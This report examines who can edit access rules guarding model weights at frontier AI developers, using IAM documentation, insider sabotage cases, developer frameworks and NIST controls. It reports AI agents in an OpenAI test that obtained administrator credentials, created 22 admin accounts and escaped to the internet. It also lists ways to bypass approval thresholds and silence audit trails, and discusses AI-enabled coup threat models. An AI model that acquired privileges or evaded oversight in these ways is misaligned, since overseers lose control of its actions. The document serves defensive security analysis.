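# Who May Change the Access Rules at Frontier AI Developers

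## What an access rule is and who can change it

An access rule specifies who may do what to which asset, such as a file, machine or program, and under what conditions. Software enforces these rules, and the branch of computer security concerned with them is called access control. Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, use access rules to restrict who may read, copy, modify or run their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They restrict access because anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

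An access rule is data stored in a file or a database, and somebody has the right to edit it. That right is separate from the right to use the asset the rule protects. An engineer may not be allowed to read a model's weights but still be allowed to edit the list of people who can. An edit to the rule's text, a group's membership, an asset's label, the list of approvers or the number of approvals required is a rule change. Rule changes are hard to control because each new protection against them is another rule that someone can edit.

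### How a cloud identity system decides a request

On large computer systems, a cloud identity system (often called IAM, for identity and access management) records who has which permissions and allows or denies each request. These systems all use much the same vocabulary. In the documentation for Google Cloud, which rents out computing, a principal is a person or system that can receive permissions, and a role is a named collection of permissions. An administrator gives a principal permissions by granting it a role on a particular resource, such as a storage bucket, and can't grant a single permission directly. Google Cloud describes that grant as an edit to the resource's "allow policy", a short text listing who holds which role.

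Resources sit inside projects, projects inside folders, and folders inside an organisation. A role granted on any of these containers also applies to everything inside it, so an auditor who wants to know who can read one storage bucket has to read the bucket's own policy and the policy of every container above it.

According to *How IAM works*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), each request includes the principal, the action, the resource and context such as the time, the network address and any tags on the resource. The system then gathers every policy that applies. AWS (2025) explains that the system denies requests by default, an explicit "allow" overrides that default, and an explicit "deny" anywhere overrides any number of allows. Limits that the organisation sets from above must also permit the request. The root user, the login that created the account, is the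 exception to the default and starts with full access.

A request to change the rules goes through the same procedure as any other request. AWS lists launching a server, deleting a storage bucket and changing a group's membership as examples of what an authorised principal might do. AWS's *IAM identities and credentials* explains that users, groups, roles and policies are all stored objects that an administrator can add, edit and remove. When someone asks to edit a policy, the system checks whether that person has permission to edit it, but does not assess whether the new policy is wise.

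### Three approvals, and the person who can edit the number

An approval requirement means that people must agree to an action before this otherwise automatic process lets it go ahead. The approval threshold is the number of distinct people who must agree.

A hypothetical developer keeps the weights of its strongest model in a storage bucket labelled "restricted". Nobody may read a restricted bucket until three members of a six-person approver group agree. But the number three is set in a file that one administrator can edit. Even though the software correctly enforces whatever number is in the file, the administrator can change it to one, get a single friendly approver to agree, read the weights and then change it back to three.

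The example is close to real products. Google Cloud sells a service called Privileged Access Manager, which gives people powerful roles for a limited time. A sample settings file in Google Cloud's *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* contains the line "approvalsNeeded: 3", which means that three approvals are needed before someone gets administrative control over storage for up to two hours. The page lists the permissions needed to edit such a file, and the consent of the current approvers isn't among them. As a partial safeguard, the editor can't change the number of approvals while a request is waiting. But the editor can change the list of approvers, and the new list applies to the waiting request, so an administrator could replace three reluctant approvers.

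AWS built its equivalent differently. Its Multi-party approval service requires a team of at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two. AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval* says that an administrator can only request a new threshold or a new approver, and that the change takes effect once the team approves it. *UpdateApprovalTeam*, AWS's reference page for programmers, gives the same condition for any update to an active team. In the invented example, lowering the required approvals from three to one would therefore need the approvers' agreement. Whether that change should need more agreement than reading the weights does is a separate question.

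Even with that safeguard, the identity administrators who manage approvers' accounts could reset an approver's credentials, or alter the sign-in process, and vote in the approver's name. AWS (2026) gave this as its reason for adding a one-time code to each vote in February 2026. The approver now receives a six-digit code by email and has ten minutes to enter it. This closes the route AWS described, but it requires some trust in whoever runs the approvers' email.

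### Policy as code

Many organisations no longer let administrators edit access rules by hand on the running system. They keep the rules in text files, record every version, and change them the way they would change a program. In *What is policy as code (PaC)?*, IBM's Chrystal R. China (2026) describes the aim as machine-readable rules that run automatically whenever a developer or system proposes a change or makes a request.

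To change a rule, an engineer typically copies the rule files, edits them and submits the difference as a proposal. Automatic checks run on the proposal, and colleagues read it and approve or reject it. After approval, the engineer merges the edit into the main copy, and a program adjusts the running systems to match. The live permissions are what those systems allow at a given moment, which may differ from what the files specify.

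The review step has its own settings. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, a team can protect the main copy so that nobody can merge an edit without approval. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes further settings. A team can designate owners for certain files, who must approve any edit to them. GitHub can also discard an approval as stale if the author changes the proposal afterward, which prevents someone from getting approval for a harmless edit and then swapping in another. However, GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* also documents an option that lets named people or programs skip the required proposal altogether.

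For the hypothetical developer, policy as code is an improvement. The administrator's edit from three to one now appears as a one-character proposal with a name attached, and a colleague has to accept it. The improvement is lost if the administrator can add a name to the bypass list or change the setting directly on the running system.

### Ways to change the outcome without breaking any rule

Lowering the number is only one of the administrator's options. Each item below uses permissions that some administrator might legitimately hold.

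- Edit the rule. The administrator adds an exception, for instance that the infrastructure team may read restricted buckets for maintenance without approval.
- Join the approver group. The administrator adds friends, or accounts under their own control, until three votes are available. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* allows a group to serve as approver, so the right to manage that group's membership may be enough. It also allows programs and AI agents to approve requests, if an administrator turns that option on.
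- Lower the threshold, as in the original example.
- Relabel the asset. The rule covers buckets labelled "restricted". If the administrator changes the label to "internal", the rule stays word for word the same and no longer applies to the weights.
- Change the live setting directly. Google Cloud's approval service carries out an approved request by adding an entry to the resource's allow policy and removing it later. Someone who can edit that policy by another route can add the same entry with no request and no approvals, while the settings file still reads "three".
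- Switch off the record. This opens no door by itself, but it makes the other five harder to discover. Google Cloud, for example, lets administrators of the approval service silence some or all of its notifications, though it writes the events to a separate audit log as well.

None of these requires a software flaw. A security team that looks only for break-ins and forbidden actions could miss all six, because the system recorded the first five as permitted and, in the sixth, recorded less than before.

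### Why this matters at a frontier developer

Frontier developers use approval rules of this sort. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post from when GPT-4 was the company's main model, describes an internal service called AccessManager. The service helped staff find and request narrow roles, with approval by several people if the role's policy required it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary, adds that OpenAI required such approval for access to unreleased weights and for infrastructure changes. Because the policy sets the approval requirement, whoever can edit a role's policy can decide whether anyone's approval is needed at all. That work belongs to identifiable staff. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that designs and builds the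 access systems protecting model weights.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most developed argument that these editing rights could matter to a whole society. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. AI systems that outperform human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy could do much of that work instead. A handful of people with sole access to such systems might then take over a country, even an established democracy.

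A handful of people could end up with sole access to a developer's strongest models. As models become more dangerous, developers will have good reasons to restrict them, even from their own employees. Davidson and colleagues argue that these restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Employees would find this hard to prevent. Once AI systems do the research, the human researchers who now need access to strong models may no longer be there. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the most significant security threat comes from insiders, "especially senior executives", who might hold or demand the permissions needed to reach models without safeguards. Security should therefore withstand even the most senior people in the company.

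They raise the obvious objection that a powerful leader could simply remove the protections. They answer that some protections, such as government oversight, are beyond one leader's reach, and that a leader will struggle to justify removing those that take up little of researchers' time. They also suspect that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came to them without effort. I see no reason to dismiss that last point, and it matters for access rules because a rule that takes several people and some days to undo may deter a tempted executive, even if a determined one could eventually get past it.

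This argument is about what could happen. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Capabilities have since advanced, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Controlling rule changes would matter even without the risk of a coup, because the same edit from three to one would help a spy who wants to copy the weights for a foreign government.

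### Three actors

A rogue administrator has legitimate editing rights and misuses them alone. Requiring a second person's consent is a good defence, provided the administrator can't choose or impersonate that person.

An outsider may hold an administrator's rights by stealing a login, and an AI agent may have been given them to do its job. OpenAI treated its internal models as a high-risk case because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. It has cut back standing privileges, meaning permissions held all the time, and it monitors models for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. It also expects models to drive most security work soon, which would make agents with administrative rights common. Approvals would then be harder to count, because if the agent that proposes a rule change and the agent that approves it are copies of one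 model, they may not count as two independent approvals.

Leadership doesn't need editing rights, because it can give orders to the people who have them. In the invented example, the chief executive asks for the weights, and three approvers who all report to the chief executive agree. Their approval meets the threshold, and the log is complete. Requiring five approvers instead of three would change little if the extra two could also lose their jobs for refusing. A check on leadership needs an approver whom leadership can't dismiss, or enough delay and publicity for someone outside to object.

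### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the useful evidence on controlling rule changes comes from outside AI companies. Reports of administrators who took over their own systems show that the danger is real and how particular cases unfolded, but they don't show how often it happens, because undetected cases go unreported. Documents from developers and standards bodies show what a company has promised or what an auditor might ask for, but the permissions in force may differ.

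Mathematical proofs can cover every possible sequence of rule changes, which testing cannot, but they hold only for a simplified model of the system. Tests on cloud services show which editing rights people can use to gain wider access on real products. Studies of reviewers measure how often a person asked to approve a change notices what is wrong with it, and therefore how much protection a second approval adds.

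Blockchains and constitutions have the longest public records of people trying to limit how they can change their own rules later. Blockchain projects with large sums at stake have used votes and activation delays, which are fixed waits between approving a change and its taking effect. Constitutions show what happens over decades when a country entrenches a rule, making it harder to change than ordinary law. Neither is much like a company in which one person can dismiss the voters, so their lessons apply best to the parts of a developer's system that leadership doesn't control.

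## Cases in which administrators took control of their own systems

Court files and government reports describe several administrators who changed the rules on systems they maintained. These records are detailed because police, prosecutors or auditors became involved. They omit takeovers that nobody detected and attempts that administrators gave up because a colleague had to approve the change, so they can't show how often controls worked.

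The 2005 study of insider sabotage by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Secret Service covers more cases but has the same gaps, because it drew on known incidents. Individual cases are still useful for tracing the order of events, including what rights a person started with, what they changed, who noticed, and how the owner got control back. They can also help in judging whether a second approver would have made a difference.

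### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

From 2003 to July 2008, Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in the department that ran San Francisco's computer network. According to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), he had full administrative access to FiberWAN, a new fibre-optic network that connected city departments to email, databases and the internet. The other engineers had the same access at first. Anyone with it could change the network's settings, including the password that protected them.

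Childs shut others out of the network in stages. In spring 2007 his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, returned from another assignment to find the administrative passwords changed and the backup copies of the network's settings gone from a shared server. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password, fearing that management would get it from him. Over the next year he turned off a feature that lets an owner recover a device after losing its password, and he kept the settings in a type of memory that a power cut would erase. He also installed equipment that let him connect from home without leaving a record. On 8 July 2008 he disabled the physical ports that engineers use as a last resort on the five core devices. The next morning he changed the password and limited administrative access to those devices to one computer.

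His manager, Herbert Tong, had noticed the problem more than a year earlier. In May 2007 a city department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away, and Ybanez told Tong that he couldn't get into the network to fix it. Tong understood the danger, but he was under pressure to finish the network and feared that Childs would do less work if confronted. When Childs took long leaves, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he hadn't used them. In February 2008 Tong finally told Childs to hand the passwords over. Childs refused, giving as one reason that he had copyrighted the city's network settings as his own work. The department's chief operating officer didn't learn that Childs had sole access until June, after Childs had angrily confronted a security manager who was taking inventory of equipment.

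On 9 July managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them false ones. For twelve days neither city staff nor outside experts could get administrative access. The network kept running for more than 65 departments, but nobody could repair it, change it or add a department, and the city postponed planned electrical work in case a power cut wiped the settings. The city regained control on 21 July, when Childs, through his lawyer, gave the correct passwords and the backups to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The city paid consultants $646,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user, and the trial court sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeal court upheld the conviction.

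If the system had required a second engineer's agreement to change the administrative password, Childs couldn't have taken sole control in 2007 without a willing colleague. But two people did agree to one of his most damaging changes. In December 2007, after a power cut had wiped the settings of one department's device, Childs suggested storing them safely and turning off password recovery instead. The department's information security officer and Tong agreed because the change would make the device harder to hack. Childs then turned off password recovery on every device of that type across the city. His reason was sensible for a single device, but the change was dangerous because backups were missing and only one person held the password. An approver who looked only at the proposed edit would not have seen either problem.

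Childs testified that he had acted to protect the network from managers who were careless about security. Expert testimony partly supported him. Three experts said it was unwise to ask for a password over a speakerphone, as the managers did on 9 July, and a defence expert said managers generally don't need administrative access. But Childs had also refused Ybanez, a network engineer with a clean background check. Once the city had the passwords, it gave several engineers access and put a backup on a server they could all reach.

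### Nickolas Sharp and the one-day logs

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and cloud administrator at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment, and part of his job was cloud security. SecurityWeek notes that the US Justice Department never named the company in the indictment or its press releases. SecureWorld (2021), quoting the indictment, reported that Sharp had administrator access to the company's AWS systems and the highest level of rights on its GitHub account.

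In December 2020 Sharp used those rights to copy about 155 of the company's code repositories, along with other confidential data. He then set the retention period for certain AWS logs to one day, after which the system would automatically delete the evidence. He also renamed session files so that his activity would look like the work of colleagues (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*).

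The company discovered the breach and assembled a team to deal with it, which included Sharp. While helping with the clean-up, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. He had been hiding his internet address behind a commercial privacy service, but his home connection failed at about 2:16 one morning during the copying. When it came back, the copying resumed for a time from his real address. He was exposed because that address appeared in a record of connections to GitHub, while the shortened retention period applied to logs on AWS. Without the outage, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case, and perhaps none.

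Ubiquiti refused to pay. It found and removed a second backdoor and changed every employee's credentials, according to a summary on Slashdot. Sharp remained an employee until about 1 April 2021, so for some months he was helping the company restore the control he had taken. After FBI agents searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an outsider had gained top-level access to the company's AWS accounts. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*), he had used credentials that came with his own role. The company's share price fell by about 20% after the stories appeared. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a six-year sentence.

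A second approver for rule changes wouldn't have stopped this theft, because Sharp didn't need to change a rule to copy the data. But a request to cut log retention to one day is hard to justify, and an approver who saw it in December might have asked why. The approver would have had to be someone other than Sharp's subordinates or friends, which can be difficult to arrange in a small group of cloud administrators. Keeping a copy of the logs where no administrator could shorten or delete it would have protected them more directly.

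### Daniel Rhyne and the deleted administrators

Daniel Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey who specialised in virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. In *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne*, FBI special agent Timothy Lee (2024) described how Rhyne came to control the whole network. On 9 November 2023, someone using Rhyne's laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for a domain administrator account, which can change policies for every computer and user in an organisation. Anyone who could read the spreadsheet could therefore change everyone's permissions, regardless of their own.

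On the morning of 25 November, the Saturday after Thanksgiving, Rhyne used that account to schedule about 16 tasks. The first group, set to start at 4 p.m., would delete 13 domain administrator accounts and change the passwords of 301 users and the local administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Other tasks would shut down dozens of servers over several days in December.

At about 4 p.m., the company's network administrators began to receive notices of hundreds of password resets. They soon found that every domain administrator account except the one Rhyne was using was gone. At 4:44 p.m. employees received an email demanding 20 bitcoin, worth about $750,000. A delay before a change takes effect is useful only if someone is watching for the change. The tasks had been waiting on the company's central server since shortly after 8 a.m., and an alert about them during those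 nearly eight hours could have prevented the lockout.

The FBI's complaint describes how investigators identified Rhyne but not how the company restored its administrators. Investigators traced the session to a hidden virtual machine that Rhyne's work account and laptop had used. The machine's password was the same as the new password on the 301 user accounts. Rhyne pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026 to extortion and intentional damage to a computer, according to *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2026). *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports that he received 32 months in prison.

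Of the cases that reached a court, a second approver would probably have helped most in this one. Few legitimate jobs require deleting 13 administrator accounts at once, so anyone asked to confirm it would have had good reason to refuse. The approval would have had to come from an account whose password wasn't in the same spreadsheet, because otherwise Rhyne could have approved his own request under a colleague's name.

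### The allegations at the National Labor Relations Board

Childs, Sharp and Rhyne all acted against their employers' wishes. In a disputed case from 2025, senior officials allegedly ordered staff to hand over administrator rights at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. Daniel Berulis, who worked on the NLRB's cloud systems, made a sworn declaration about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump set up to cut waste and modernise government software. Berulis's lawyers sent the declaration to Congress in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). The claims from it reported below are allegations.

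Berulis stated that on 3 March 2025 a senior technology official passed on instructions to give DOGE staff "tenant owner" accounts, the highest level in the agency's Microsoft cloud. The holder of such an account can create and delete other accounts, change roles and policies, and restrict what the logs show. According to Berulis, even the agency's chief information officer didn't have that much access. Berulis had to give a reason and get approval for powerful roles, and could hold the most powerful one available to him for at most an hour. The official allegedly also said that nobody was to keep records of the new accounts. Staff had no chance to offer the read-only auditor roles that the agency already used.

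Over the following days Berulis found several changes that he couldn't trace to anyone. Users reported trouble logging in, and he discovered that someone had altered, without paperwork or approval, sign-in rules that had been in place for more than a year. The second login step for mobile devices was off, as were some monitoring tools, and logs for part of the period were missing. He also saw an unusual outflow of about 10 gigabytes of data. The agency's staff later corrected altered network rules, closed an opening to the public internet and improved their monitoring. Berulis said that an instruction in early April stopped them from reporting the matter to the government's cyber incident team.

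The agency's acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, denied that it had given DOGE access or that DOGE had asked for any, and said an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined the period from 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff had formal assignments at the agency, in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). It reported that NLRB officials dated DOGE's first contact to 15 April, the day after Berulis's disclosure. GAO's auditors checked sign-in logs for the two staff members' main accounts and found no sign-ins.

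GAO's finding doesn't settle what happened in March, because the auditors left that period out to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general. That investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026). Even for the later months, the auditors couldn't confirm how much access the agency had granted, because the agency had deleted the two staff members' accounts on individual systems in August 2025. Wired described this as eliminating the records of what DOGE staff had accessed. GAO described a narrower loss, since the main accounts and their sign-in logs survived. Berulis wrote that the missing logs and disabled tools made it impossible to establish exactly what data had left, and much of his evidence that DOGE was responsible is based on timing.

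If Berulis is right, the agency already had an approval system and officials told staff to bypass it. Adding a second approver from the same staff wouldn't have helped, because the alleged order was to give DOGE whatever it asked for. An approver outside the agency could have refused, or at least recorded the order.

### Unauthorised prompt changes at xAI

xAI has had two public cases of an insider changing a rule without permission. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, the instructions the model receives before it answers anyone. A system prompt governs what a model says rather than who may use it, but as with access rules, the company must control who can edit it.

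In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

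In both cases the public noticed the change through Grok's output. Nobody outside the company would see a comparable edit to the list of people who may copy a model's weights. In the May case, unlike Rhyne's, policy already required a second approval. xAI didn't explain in its statement how the person got past this requirement, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a bypass permission like the one GitHub offers, a careless reviewer or something else. Publishing the prompts makes later edits easier to spot, but only if the company runs the version it publishes.

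### AI agents with administrator access at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident were AI models that began with very few rights. OpenAI was testing them in a closed environment to measure how well they could attack computer systems, and had turned off some safeguards to get an accurate result. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents shared a login for an internal service that supplied software packages. They weren't supposed to have administrative rights or unrestricted internet access.

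On 26 June agents obtained administrator credentials for the package service, and one of them created a lasting account there. OpenAI closed that route in early July, but agents later found others. By 19 July they had administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's cloud and had reached credentials connected to its cloud identity system. OpenAI eventually counted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Each account changed the access rules by adding a new principal to a powerful role, and no employee had requested any of them.

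OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the package service, responders found the unauthorised account and took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The full response began with an alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related activity involving roles in the package service. OpenAI initially saw no connection with the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier, but it found the link on 20 July and made the incident public on 21 July.

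To regain control, responders removed the 22 accounts on 20 July and began to rebuild the compromised systems. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of models involved and locked down their weights, though it found one more copy running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the activity. OpenAI maintains that the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

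The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed later in 2026, alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, that the company ignored or missed signs of their escape, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are claims in a lawsuit, and the figure is for losses of control in general, not administrator takeovers specifically. If the figure is accurate, the public knows the details of only a small part of what happened.

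The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on identity changes came first, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found. The difference matters for judging the value of monitoring, because OpenAI's monitoring exposed the problem only in the second account.

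A second approver for new administrator accounts would have done little here if the compromised service also enforced the approval. The agents never submitted a request that someone could reject. A second opinion might have helped more when people decided to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. A reviewer would have needed that information and the authority to keep the test switched off.

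## What AI developers and security standards say about changing access rules

AI developers' public documents bear on three separate questions: who must approve access to the model weights, who may change that approval rule, and who may change the company's safety framework (its published policy for managing severe risks). A company can be strict about one and lax about another. For example, the hypothetical developer could require three approvals to read the weights and a board vote to amend its framework, but let a single administrator change the number of approvals required.

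OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they approve access to model weights and how they amend their frameworks, but neither has said clearly who may change the rules for approving access.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on frontier AI. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval". The framework doesn't state how many people must approve or what positions they hold. Only authorised staff may use the interfaces that reach the weights, and OpenAI regularly reviews the controls on those interfaces. The framework says OpenAI "may" monitor and log the granting of such access, but doesn't promise that it will record every grant.

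A regular review could catch an administrator who lowered the threshold from three to one and left it there, but it could easily miss one who changed it back the same afternoon, unless the reviewers also looked at the history of the settings.

In a 2024 post on research infrastructure, OpenAI gave more detail about AccessManager, its internal approval service. The policies that determined who could approve access could be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage containing model weights expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. OpenAI didn't say who could edit the policies.

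According to the post, OpenAI kept its infrastructure settings as code, and several people had to approve any merge into the branch that it deployed. An automated process enforced the expected settings, usually several times a day. Lowering a threshold in AccessManager would also have needed several approvals if its policies were part of that code, but it might have needed none if administrators edited the policies on a separate screen.

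Even if AccessManager was well protected, someone with enough rights in Microsoft's Azure cloud could perhaps have granted access to the storage directly, because OpenAI relied on Azure to authorise that access. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes made it vital to allow exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but it didn't say who could approve an exception.

OpenAI changed much of this environment after its agents gained administrator rights in July 2026. It cut standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also said it was improving how it collects and monitors security logs.

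OpenAI's new monitoring system examines what models do during training and testing. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures should make it harder for an agent to acquire the right to edit access rules. They do less to restrain an employee who already has that right, because the monitoring OpenAI describes is of models, not employees. OpenAI didn't announce any new approval requirement for creating administrators or editing access rules.

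OpenAI is more specific about how it changes its governance framework. Several senior officials may propose an update, including the chief information security officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, may also propose one. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update.

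OpenAI titles this part of the framework "Update and approval process", but it doesn't name anyone who must approve an update. The two boards may be able to block a change in practice, but the text doesn't specify whether they can or whether they see the change before it takes effect.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older document, assigns decisions about safeguards more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. Because leadership decides, this arrangement offers limited protection if leadership is the problem. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

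### Anthropic

Anthropic's (2026) safety policy web page still includes a non-binding outline of security plans from October 2024. The company planned to use multi-party authorisation and mandatory code review to remove permanent, high-level access to model weights. Staff would instead receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible, after responding to a prompt on a hardware security device, giving a reason and getting an employee's approval. Anthropic said many of the measures in the outline were already in place.

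Anthropic, like OpenAI, comes closest to controlling changes to access rules with a requirement about code. Anthropic planned to define all new production infrastructure in code and have its Security team review infrastructure changes. Companies often keep cloud permissions in the same code, so the team would probably see a proposal to lower an approval threshold. But Anthropic didn't say whether the team could reject the proposal, or who would review a change that the Security team wanted.

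Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, lets the company change these measures. Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as robust as its existing ones but warns that "specifics may change", so it could replace multi-party authorisation with something it considered equally good. It promises to report updates in its periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers model weight security in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models, alongside reviews of proposed code changes.

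Anthropic has also made a recommendation to the industry that covers company leaders. It argues that once AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. This will likely require controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged technical employees, from getting around an internal usage policy.

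Controls like that would have to cover executives' orders to change permissions. Anthropic doesn't say how a developer should do this, and it states that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It plans to collect logs of all its own critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Such a search might find a suspicious rule change, but someone could already have copied the weights by then.

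Anthropic's procedure for amending the policy is firmer than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

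The Trust's role is still limited, because Anthropic only has to consult it about changing the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also needed the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer can propose amendments and makes judgment calls about what the existing text means. An outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

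This procedure applies to changes in the policy's wording. An administrator who edits a cloud permission isn't amending the policy, so the edit wouldn't need a board vote.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that three other developers published in 2025 described security mostly in terms of goals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched dangerous capabilities to recommended levels of security, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to limit access to a model in its highest risk category to a small number of experts. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

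Those commitments concern theft and access, not changes to the access rules. A company could meet Meta's, for example, by limiting access to a list of five experts, even if a single administrator could add a sixth. xAI's promise of stricter review after the Grok incident of May 2025 was more relevant to rule changes, but it covered system prompt edits, not permissions to copy weights.

### Why missing details prove little

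Developers have good reasons not to publish every security detail. In 2024 OpenAI withheld details of how it detects intrusions, and Anthropic kept its outline general to avoid helping attackers. Either company might require five approvals for every change to an access rule without disclosing it. OpenAI also undergoes audits under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. Auditors examine how a company manages access and system changes, but their detailed findings aren't normally public.

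Developers have a good security reason to withhold the names of administrators who can edit permissions, since a spy could use them to choose targets. An attacker would probably gain less from learning that such edits need the consent of two departments. Unless developers disclose at least that much, outsiders can't tell a company with a strong unpublished control from one that has never considered the problem.

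### NIST's two-person controls

Security standards have covered changes to access rules for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that federal agencies must draw on and many companies use voluntarily. It uses the term "dual authorization" for requiring two people to agree. The table applies the relevant controls to the hypothetical developer.

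| Control | Requirement | Effect at the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) | Two authorised people must approve the commands or actions that the organisation selects | Nobody can read the weights alone |
| CM-5 | The organisation must define and enforce limits on who can change a system | Only certain staff can edit the file that contains the number three |
| CM-5(4) | Two people must approve and carry out changes to the components and information that the organisation selects | One administrator can't change three to one |
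| AU-9(5) | Two people must approve moving or deleting the audit records that the organisation selects | One administrator can't erase the record of an edit |

CM-5(4) applies most directly to rule changes. NIST expects both people to have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct. The agreement to turn off password recovery in the Childs case showed why that expertise matters. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

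An administrator could exploit a gap in these controls. The organisation chooses and lists the files, commands and records that need two people's approval. If one person can remove the approval file from that list, CM-5(4) no longer protects the file. A careful organisation would put the list itself under dual authorization, but NIST does not require it.

A company that applied AU-9(5) only to manual deletion could miss a shortened retention period like the one Nickolas Sharp set. Protecting the retention setting with CM-5(4) as well would be safer.

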